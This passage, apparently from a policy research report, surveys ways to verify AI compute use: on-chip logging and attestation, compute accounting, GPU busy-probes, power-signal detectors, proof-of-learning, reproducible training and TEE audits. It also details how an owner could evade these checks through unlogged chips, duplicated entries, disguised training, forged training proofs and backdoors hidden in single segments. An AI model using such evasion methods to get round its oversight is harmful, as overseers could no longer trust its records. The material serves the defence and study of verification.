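Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 chips that issue certificates and ten that don't. The 1,000 chips' certificates would all be genuine, but the record would leave out whatever the other ten computed or passed on. Similarly, a host processor without the approved software could give a logging accelerator instructions that the record doesn't include, even though the accelerator's certificates would be genuine.

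Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip verify that its neighbours run the required software before exchanging data with them. The main processor could also list the identity of every chip in the certificate, so that a verifier would notice added or missing chips. Encrypted connections or repeated challenges would then show that nobody had swapped a chip after the check.

The list of chips is itself hard to establish. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a host processor can detect only its own connections, and a network switch only the devices attached to it. Chips in large clusters also fail often enough that the list would keep changing. Even a few compromised chips could link clusters that the record treats as separate, making one large training run look like several small ones.

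### Finding the weights, and jobs that have none

Snapshots are useful only if the firmware can locate the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the firmware record the memory areas the owner claims to have used, along with the compiled code, so that the verifier can later check the claim against the source code. A stricter option is for the chip to run training code only if a server the verifier trusts has approved and signed it, much as Apple's devices run only signed apps. The declarations in a workload certificate address the same problem, but Baker and colleagues say that checking them remains an unsolved problem when the owner disguises the model or data.

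AI accelerators also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no model weights to record. If the firmware exempts these jobs, it needs a reliable way to recognize them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power, network traffic and processor activity. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against owners who try to disguise training as something else.

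Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could move scientific work to other types of chip, or that the verifier could repeat parts of a simulation, as it would for training. If the work isn't sensitive, the owner could let the verifier look at it. Until there is a dependable method, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The verifier could then draw conclusions only about the remaining chips, and would press the owner to log more chips over time.

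The owner would also have to keep records of every training run that might appear in a snapshot, including those far too small to break a rule, because a single shard doesn't show the size of the run it came from.

### Chips already sold, and designers the verifier distrusts

In 2023, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the security features that snapshots require. Shavit notes that governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. A company could train on them without leaving any record, so the system can reliably detect only runs that exceed their combined capacity. For some of these chips, a permanently paired host processor that has the required security features could manage the logging. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

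New chips would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters that count operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to require such features everywhere.

Firmware logging gives a state another reason to distrust a chip designed in a rival country, because the rival's government could pressure the chipmaker to sign firmware that sometimes fails to log. The chipmaker normally controls the signing keys, so the parties would have to revoke them and give someone the verifier trusts the authority to approve firmware. They could also jointly create the reference values for attestation.

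The hardware needs checking as well. Engineers can take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published design. This would show that the factory had followed the design, but not that the design was free of backdoors. Open-source security components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would help, but Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must also confirm that the rest of the chip depends on them.

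Even false performance figures would weaken the inspections. If chips were secretly twice as fast as the designer claimed, the run in the example would need only half as many. With 75 inspections a year, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 68%.

### Are today's chips secure enough?

Baker and colleagues judge that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features from leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for anchoring a chip's security. Chipmakers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and Nvidia's GPUs have no separate module used only for security. Companies also have commercial reasons to prioritize speed and release dates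 over security. They usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture.

Some evidence suggests that firmware could be secure enough to keep the record. Breaking secure boot on iPhones was common in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. Baker and colleagues also allow that existing features might be good enough.

Ansari argues that the hardware should reveal tampering, as in the IAEA's inspections, rather than be impossible to tamper with. This fits Shavit's plan well, because inspectors don't need the chip to resist every physical attack. But it doesn't help if someone can exploit a flaw through software alone, which may leave no physical trace. For a verifier facing a state, such flaws are probably the greater weakness of logging on the chip, and they are hard to rule out without years of outside testing.

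### What has been built

*ASCEND-CC* showed that modified firmware on a commercial accelerator can check a model before running it. Most other work has attached certificates to software on the host. An early example is AICert, which the startup Mithril Security developed with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

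AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that measures a machine's software at startup and signs the results, much as a processor does for a confidential VM. AICert adds hashes of the base model, code and data before training, and of the finished weights afterwards, then requests a signed report of all these values. A user can check the software against a published version and compare the other hashes with the files the developer claims to have used.

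Aguirre and Millet hope that such certificates could show that a model contains no copyrighted data or backdoors, but Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data. Someone else has to examine both. The user must also trust the cloud provider, which supplies a virtual TPM. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the training software itself reports the figure for computing power. At its release, AICert worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Millet's *AICert v1.0* describes full training runs as a future goal.

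*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) goes considerably further, with a prototype that runs in a confidential VM on Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100. The prototype can certify pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions without revealing the model or data, and each certificate includes the GPU's own attestation. It added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

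Chantasantitam and colleagues used a multiset hash to identify datasets too large for protected memory. Training programs read such datasets from an ordinary disk in random order, so the host could change a record before the program used it, and a hash of the whole file made in advance wouldn't reveal the change. The program instead updates the multiset hash each time it reads a record, so the final value covers the data it used. A multiset hash combines the records' individual hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order, for example by adding them, whereas an ordinary hash of the records as they arrived would depend on their order.

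They also modelled the protocol in a formal verification tool and confirmed that it is secure under their assumptions, which include trustworthy GPU hardware and no physical attacks. The prototype therefore has the same weakness as other TEEs when the prover owns the machine.

Commercial services still lag behind the prototypes. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor that offers a certificate linking each output to its input, the model's weights and the TEE that produced it. The closest examples were from Anthropic and Google, which sign a model's intermediate reasoning, but these signatures don't cover the whole computation.

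AICert and the H100 prototype also issue certificates only on request, so they can't show that the GPU did no other work. A daemon in a TEE has the same limitation.

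## How could an auditor tell that workloads are missing from the log?

A valid signature on a certificate or log entry is good evidence that a workload ran, but not that it was the only one. Completeness is harder to check than integrity because an auditor can check integrity against a hash received earlier, while an unlogged workload leaves no hash to compare. To notice that a workload is missing, the auditor has to know from another source how many entries there should be or how much work the hardware did.

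Sampling more log entries can expose false entries but not missing workloads. A record of the data centre's outside connections wouldn't be enough either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, but notes that finding hidden work inside it would require separate checks on how heavily the hardware was used.

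### Counts, continuous power and licences

Even if a chip signs a certificate for every workload, its owner may withhold some of them. Baker and colleagues suggest four remedies: a protected count of certificates, memory that stays continuously powered, compute accounting, and licences that expire unless records arrive.

A chip can keep a protected counter that goes up by one whenever it signs a certificate. Suppose a verifier holds 4,990 certificates from a chip whose signed count stands at 5,000. Ten are missing, and if each certificate includes its number, the verifier knows which ten to ask for. This method can expose even one short job missing from the log. It assumes that nobody can set the counter back, that the verifier can query the chip itself, and that the chip signs a certificate for every workload. The last condition is harder to guarantee, because a chip might run some work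 under firmware that issues no certificates. Its count would then be correct, but the record would be incomplete.

The chip also has to keep the count between jobs. A chip without protected permanent storage could keep it in ordinary memory, which is erased when the chip loses power. If the chip also stored a random secret there at start-up, it could later prove to the verifier that it still had the same secret, and so that the count had never restarted. An owner who cut the power would erase the count but could not replace it with a lower one.

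This assumes that nobody can alter the memory while it is powered, and that interruptions are rare enough to investigate. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's figures for training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would have about 14 a month. Not all of them would cut the power to a chip, but planned maintenance would add other interruptions.

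A licence gives the owner a reason to deliver the records. The chip works only while its licence is valid, and the verifier renews the licence after receiving the previous period's records. On its own, the licence exposes only an owner who sends nothing, because a verifier who received 4,990 certificates would still renew it if they didn't know about the other ten. The chip must also enforce the expiry date using a clock the owner can't stop. With a monthly licence, an owner could still do up to a month of unlogged work before the chip shut down.

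Licences may be the hardest of the four remedies for a state to accept, because they let an outsider switch off its chips. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting doesn't need the chip to keep an honest count. The verifier compares the time the hardware was available with the time the log can explain:

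U = NT − E − I

N is the number of accelerators and T is the length of the period. E is the accelerator time that logged jobs account for, I is the time the verifier has confirmed as idle, and U is the remaining unexplained time.

Consider 1,000 GPUs over 30 days:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (1,000 × 30 × 24) | 720,000 |
| Explained by the log | 612,000 |
| Verified as idle | 60,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **48,000** |

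The unexplained time is 6.7% of the total, equivalent to 67 GPUs working all month. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the hidden work could amount to

48,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.9 × 10²² FLOP

That is the most the owner could have done at this speed, not evidence that the owner did it. Some of the time would have gone to failures, restarts and waiting for data. But even if each of the 14 expected failures put an eight-GPU server out of service for a whole day, they would account for only about 2,800 GPU-hours, so the verifier would have good reason to ask about the rest.

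The calculation assumes the verifier knows how many GPUs there are. A GPU missing from the inventory isn't counted in the available time, so omitting its work from the log leaves no gap. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task.

### Errors, inflated declarations and duplicated jobs

The unexplained time is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can change it a lot. If the explained time is uncertain by 5%, or 30,600 GPU-hours, the unexplained time could be anywhere from 17,400 to 78,600 GPU-hours. Independent errors largely cancel out. With 1,000 jobs of equal size, each uncertain by 5%, the total would typically be off by about 1,000 GPU-hours. However, a wrong assumption about the speed of the chips would affect every job in the same direction, and adding more jobs would not reduce the error.

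The owner can also exploit such an error by overstating how long jobs took. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the logged jobs in the example contain about 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If they had run 10% faster, they would have needed only about 556,000 GPU-hours, leaving 104,000 unexplained instead of 48,000. At the higher speed, 104,000 GPU-hours is enough for 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the original estimate.

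A verifier therefore has to know how fast each job could have run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A declared program might also contain useless operations that serve only to account for time in the log. Re-execution would confirm that the program produces the declared result, but someone would still have to examine the code to judge whether the work was necessary.

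An owner could also hide missing workloads by logging another job twice. Suppose 40,000 of the 612,000 explained GPU-hours come from a second entry for a job that ran only once. The true unexplained time would then be 88,000 GPU-hours, but re-execution wouldn't expose the duplicate because it would give the declared result for both entries. The verifier can't reject every duplicate entry, because honest owners also repeat work, for example after a crash or when two users send the same prompt.

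For training, the verifier could supply a new random number before each job and require the owner to order the data with it. Two runs would then produce different weights, so the owner couldn't submit one result for both. This wouldn't work for computations whose results don't depend on any random choice.

For inference, the time per answer depends heavily on the batch size, the number of prompts the GPU processes together. An owner who reported smaller batches than it used could claim more GPU time for the same answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is about reproducing inference exactly rather than accounting for compute, but it is relevant here. With standard inference software, the batch size affects the last digits of the results, so the verifier needs the correct batch size to reproduce them. An exact match would be some evidence that the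 owner declared the true batch size. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek's for its V4 model, gives the same results for any batch size, so a match would not provide this evidence.

### Testing whether a GPU is busy

The example also includes 60,000 hours of verified idleness. The host controls its utilization figures, so they can't verify those hours. Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that would work even if the verifier trusted neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is doing other work, the answer should take longer.

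They built four probes, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip.

| Probe | Task | GPU tested | Main resource used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | find an input whose hash falls below a target | T4 | memory and general-purpose cores |
| Sequential delay function | square a large number repeatedly | T4 | general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | multiply large matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target | H100 | matrix units |
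| Memory-residency test | hash data stored in the GPU's memory | H100 | memory |

The hash puzzle can only be solved by trial and error. If the GPU tries R inputs per second and each succeeds with probability p, a solution takes 1/(Rp) seconds on average. Individual times vary widely, so a verifier must average the times of many puzzles. Monfared and colleagues confirmed that the times follow the expected exponential distribution, and they recommend averaging at least 20. With 20 puzzles, the average still has a standard error of 22%. To detect a 5% slowdown with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it, a verifier would need more than 4,000 puzzles.

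The delay function is more predictable. Starting from a number g, the GPU computes

y = g^(2^T) mod M

by squaring T times, where M is a large number whose prime factors the GPU doesn't know. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a single calculation can't be split among many processors. The GPU instead runs many separate calculations side by side, 256 in the main timing test. It also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check each answer without repeating all the squarings.

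In the matrix puzzle, the GPU multiplied square matrices with 32,768 rows. One such multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, but checking the result takes much less computation. To test whether C = AB, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, each check has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product, so five checks would miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32. In practice, the verifier also has to allow for rounding errors.

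Monfared and colleagues then ran language models on the same GPUs. The hash puzzle took moderately longer alongside TinyLlama (about 2 GB of memory) and longer still alongside Qwen2.5-7B (about 9 GB). Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle. The delay function responded mainly to models that used the general-purpose cores. A verifier who didn't know what kind of work might be hidden would therefore need more than one probe.

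The memory-residency test gave the clearest result. The verifier stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and asked for a hash of it at unpredictable times. Moving the data to the host's memory delayed the response by more than 350 milliseconds, and these response times did not overlap with those measured when the data stayed on the H100. Qwen2.5-72B was too large to fit beside the data, so part of the data spilled into the host's memory and the responses slowed noticeably.

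The probes themselves use power and memory, and can slow other workloads. Over ten minutes, the three computing probes noticeably raised the GPU's power draw because they ran continuously. The hash puzzle and the delay function also slowed the language models. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had little effect on power or speed, but it occupied most of the memory. Running a computing probe at an H100's full 700 watts for all 60,000 idle hours in the accounting example would consume 42 megawatt-hours.

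Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They set no thresholds for raising an alarm and did not measure how often the probes would miss hidden work or give a false alarm. They tested the probes only against language models running inference. Hidden training would probably slow the probes too, but the experiments did not measure by how much.

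### Memory challenges and wipes

The memory test suits a GPU that is supposed to be idle better than one in use, because a customer would need the memory that the test fills. The test data must fill almost the whole memory, or the test would miss workloads that fit in the rest. An H100 usually has 80 GB, so a 60 GB block of data leaves 20 GB free, which is enough for inference with a model of nearly 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. A training run spread over many GPUs could also need less than 20 GB on each one.

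A verifier could use the same method to wipe a GPU. It would fill the entire memory with random data and then ask for a hash of those data combined with a new number. A correct answer that arrived in time would show that the memory had no room left for the weights of an unlogged model. The data must be random because a GPU could recompute anything that followed a formula instead of storing it. Filling 1,000 GPUs would take 80 terabytes of data, which would take nearly two hours to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

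Wiping the GPU's memory would make it harder to continue a hidden training run across several gaps in the log. But this depends on the verifier also accounting for the host's memory, its drives and any other storage the GPU can reach. If weights can survive there, a wipe shows only that the GPU's memory was empty at that moment.

### How much work could a power meter miss?

A power meter outside the machine can measure its electricity use without relying on the host or the chip to report anything. Every operation uses energy, so this measurement limits how much hidden work is possible, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the limit is weak because the energy per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a further factor of 1.9 with the values in the calculation.

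The verifier can object only if the GPU used more energy than the declared work could have needed. The hidden work is therefore at most

C_hidden = [(r_max − r_min) × C_declared + ΔE] / r_hidden

where C_declared is the number of declared operations, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy each could have used, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy the GPU uses for everything else, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

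Declared work in a 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden operations in an 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times what the GPU could do at full speed in the declared format, because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This bound is deliberately cautious, but Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, and one workload did extra work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity.

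The bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy the declared work needs, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two transformer workloads tested on the A100 | 7.1% |
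| The GPU was never in its coldest idle state | 5.9% |

The second row depends on a trusted measurement of the GPU's clock speed, and no method of making one is ready to use. Without that measurement, re-execution leaves the bound at about 100%. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They also mention heat sensors and microphones but did not test them.

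For 1,000 GPUs over 30 days, even 5.9% would be about 42,000 GPU-hours at full speed. The figures come from one GPU model and the chip's own energy counter, and an auditor using a meter for a whole building would also have to account for cooling and power conversion. An energy total is therefore probably more useful for detecting a large discrepancy than for accounting for the last few per cent of compute.

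### Recognizing undeclared work from its power signal

A detailed power signal can reveal more than an energy total, because different workloads draw power in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work, in this case inference and idle periods on one H200. The detector raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

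This method is well suited to finding missing entries because it doesn't require examples of what the owner might hide. It raised an alarm during undeclared non-AI work 99.8% of the time, but it also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so the detector would need to raise far fewer of them or the verifier would need a way to dismiss them with little effort. Kimpson used a small model with 168 million parameters. For a GPU serving many models, the method would need recordings of all of them.

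The method also assumes that the recordings contain only declared work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier should therefore supervise the recordings and later test the detector with work that it should flag. The recordings should also cover several days, because in a smaller test, a detector using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days.

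Other researchers have instead taught classifiers to recognize training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a similar current probe to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. The classifier detected one disguised form of fine-tuning only between 48% and 88% of the time, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached about 98% using the GPU's own counters, but only 43% for the hardest disguise. This method needs no probe, but the verifier has to trust counters that the host can falsify.

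A single power meter for the building would be more practical than a probe on every GPU, which would be expensive and intrusive. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and developed a method to track it as its frequency drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

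The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. These results apply only to very large hidden runs, because the simulated run accounted for 90% of the peak power of the building's AI work. Every simulation also had several smaller training jobs running in the background, which the method was not meant to detect.

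### How small a gap would matter?

The methods differ greatly in the smallest hidden workload they could reveal.

| Method | Smallest hidden workload it could reveal | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Protected count | one job | the chip certifies every workload |
| Compute accounting | about 31,000 GPU-hours in the example, with a 5% error in explained time | the inventory and declared speeds are right |
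| Memory-residency test | a job needing more than 20 GB on an idle H100 | the job is in memory when the test arrives |
| Total energy | 5.9% to 116% of an A100's capacity | the declared work really ran |
| Supply current of each GPU | 5.1 seconds of training | the reference recordings are clean |
| Power of the whole building | a run using 90% of peak AI power, the only size simulated | the run has a regular rhythm |

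How much precision a verifier needs depends on the rule and on the size of the data centre. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 100,000 GPUs could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for all but 8% of that capacity. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 0.8%, and neither an energy total nor an estimate of job times accurate to 5% is precise enough for that. The 6.7% gap in the example would be just within the 8% limit but more than eight times the 0.8% limit.

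## How could an auditor check that a logged training job really ran?

Compute accounting depends on the jobs in the log being real. If an owner could log a training job that never ran, the false entry would account for GPU time that was used for something else. An auditor therefore needs a way to test an entry such as "tenant B trained model N from 09:00 to 17:00".

For an auditor to check that a logged job really ran, the owner has to keep much more than the log entry. Shavit proposes that developers store a training transcript for each run. The transcript contains the settings, including the random seed, the training data in the order the model processed them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. With the transcript and the training code, an auditor could in principle repeat the run and compare the final weights. Shavit considers repeating a whole run unworkable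 because it would take as much computation as the original, the developer would probably refuse to reveal its model and data, and even an honest repeat might not give exactly the same weights.

### Checking a few segments

The auditor can repeat parts of the run. During training, the owner sends the auditor a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used since the previous one. After the run, the auditor picks pairs of adjacent checkpoints at random. For each pair, the auditor checks the hashes, trains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The hashes must arrive before the auditor chooses, so that the owner can't repair a false segment after learning that the auditor will check it.

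If a fraction q of the segments is false, checking k randomly chosen segments finds at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, the same as for sampling log entries. When 1% are false, 300 checks find one about 95% of the time. In a run with 10,000 segments, those checks repeat 3% of the training.

However, one false segment doesn't make the later ones false. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a training step can follow correctly from weights that someone altered earlier. An owner who tampered with the model once would leave a single false segment among the 10,000, and 300 checks would find it only about 3% of the time. Sampling is good at exposing a run that mostly didn't happen, because most of its segments would be false. It is much weaker against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. According to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and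 colleagues, 2026), a few data points are enough to create one.

A transcript is good evidence only if retraining from it reproduces the recorded weights and the owner cannot find a false transcript that would also pass and take less computation to produce. Without the second condition, an owner could train on forbidden data and then present a transcript that lists permitted data for the same weights.

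Even a transcript that meets both requirements doesn't prove which chips did the training, or when. To establish that, the auditor has to match the transcript to a record made during training, such as the weight snapshots that firmware could take or checkpoint hashes in the daemon's log.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this kind of check as a way for someone to prove that they had done the computation needed to train a model. They observed that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using random batches of data, leaves a trail that is hard to reconstruct from the final weights alone. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log. At each recorded step i, with weights Wᵢ and data Xᵢ,

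d(Wᵢ₊₁, g(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here g is the training procedure, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the difference the verifier tolerates. The verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, rather than a random selection, on the assumption that honest training changes weights gradually.

Forging a proof can take less work than training the model, contrary to what Jia and colleagues argued. Reuel and colleagues cite two later papers that found ways for an adversary to do this, so a log could pass the verifier's checks even though the declared run never took place. The reproducibility condition tests only whether each checkpoint follows from the one before it, not whether the owner chose the data and starting weights before knowing the result.

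*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one of its methods, the developer commits to the random seed before training. If the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, the developer can't choose either to suit a model made another way.

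Their other method tests for memorisation. Models temporarily overfit to the data they have just processed, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the batches that the transcript places immediately before it. If it does no better on them than on similar data from later in the run, it probably hadn't trained on them. This test only requires running the model, so a verifier could apply it to many more checkpoints than it has the compute to retrain from.

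In Choi and colleagues' experiments, these methods caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), however, describes both kinds of proof as narrow, without rigorous guarantees and perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks, although the attack paper it cites is about proof-of-learning. A verifier can use the memorisation test to detect that a model didn't train on declared data, but can't use it to look for undeclared data without a copy of that data.

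### Why honest reruns differ

Proof-of-learning needs the tolerance ε because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds the first two numbers first, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

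A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the chip and the software. Different orders can give slightly different totals, and these differences tend to grow because each training step starts from the previous result.

Donaghy and colleagues describe several other reasons why results differ between types of chip. Some hardware multiplies and adds in one instruction that rounds once, while other hardware rounds after each operation. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas Nvidia's normally keep them. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different types of chip. The "deterministic mode" in common machine learning frameworks makes results repeatable on one machine, but doesn't make them match across types of chip.

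A verifier who tolerates these differences must also accept deliberate changes of the same size, so an owner can alter the model without failing the check if the tolerance is too large. If it is too small, the verifier will accuse honest owners. One solution is to make honest reruns identical, so that the verifier needs no tolerance.

### Making the results identical

Arun and colleagues built a library called RepOps that performs each calculation in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum:

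Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in any order, but it adds the terms within each entry from left to right. This fixed order leaves some of the hardware idle. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on a larger-memory A100. This version worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers.

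Verde uses these identical results to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to at least two providers and compares the hashes of their final weights. If the hashes differ, a referee, who may be the client, asks for the hashes of intermediate checkpoints and finds the first interval in which they differ. The providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints until the referee has isolated one training step, and then one operation within it. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each stage, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

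The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but the referee will accept a false result if all of them are dishonest. The client has to pay for at least two runs, though this is still far cheaper than a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues say costs at least 10,000 times as much as the original computation. Verde suits a customer who outsources a job. It would be harder to use on a company's secret model, because the company would have to give the model and the data to a second provider.

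Donaghy and colleagues, also at the company Gensyn, later extended RepOps to a cluster. They trained OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on 48 H100s for about 28 days. They fixed the order in which GPUs combine their gradients, made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs, and derived each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Anyone can now repeat a training step on a single Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip, and compare the result bit for bit with a published hash. Since few people could repeat the whole run, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each check some of the 80,957 steps.

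This precision made training on the full cluster 5.2 times slower than with optimized PyTorch, not counting the hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the measured speeds imply that training was 6.7 times slower. The run used 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic because reproducible 16-bit training was slower still, and the model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit version.

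OPEN-1B also shows how the spacing of checkpoints affects an audit. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step. The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so repeating the segment between two consecutive checkpoints would take about 25 hours. A checkpoint with the optimizer's state takes up about 16 gigabytes, and the whole series about 13 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint at every step would cut the time to repeat a segment to about 15 minutes but would require 1.3 petabytes of storage.

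### AFTUNE: checking small blocks in a TEE

Most companies wouldn't publish their checkpoints. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs. Afterwards, a TEE on one of the provider's processors repeats parts of the work and tells the client only whether those parts were correct.

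A large model doesn't fit in the memory of such a TEE, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider records what enters and leaves each block, including the layers' inputs and outputs, the gradients that pass between them, and the weights and optimizer state at the first and last step. The provider sends hashes of these values to the client during training and keeps the values themselves.

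When the client selects a block, the TEE checks the stored values against the hashes, repeats the calculation and confirms that the results match within a tolerance. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a chain. It starts from values the client can rely on: its own training data and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract.

The choice of block size involves a trade-off, as these results for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples show:

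| Block size | Slowdown of training | Data stored | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

The TEE is far slower than the GPU. With Llama-3.1-8B and the middle block size, a single TEE would need about 1.7 hours to check all 128 blocks of a training run that took about a minute. The client could use several TEEs at once, but would normally check only a sample of the blocks.

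A client who knows what kind of cheating to look for can choose better blocks to check. If the provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would reveal it 87% of the time. If the provider replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking even 20% of the blocks would reveal it only 36% of the time, because the false data enter at just a few blocks. The client could raise this to 98% with half as many checks by choosing only blocks that take in training data. The client should also wait until training has finished before checking, because the provider might otherwise learn from the TEE's activity which blocks the client prefers.

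Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide harmful changes within the tolerance. During training, the changes needed to alter the model's behaviour were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so they would be hard to hide. As with any TEE on the provider's own machine, a provider that defeated the TEE could approve its own false blocks.

### ReplayAudit: using the records to choose the checks

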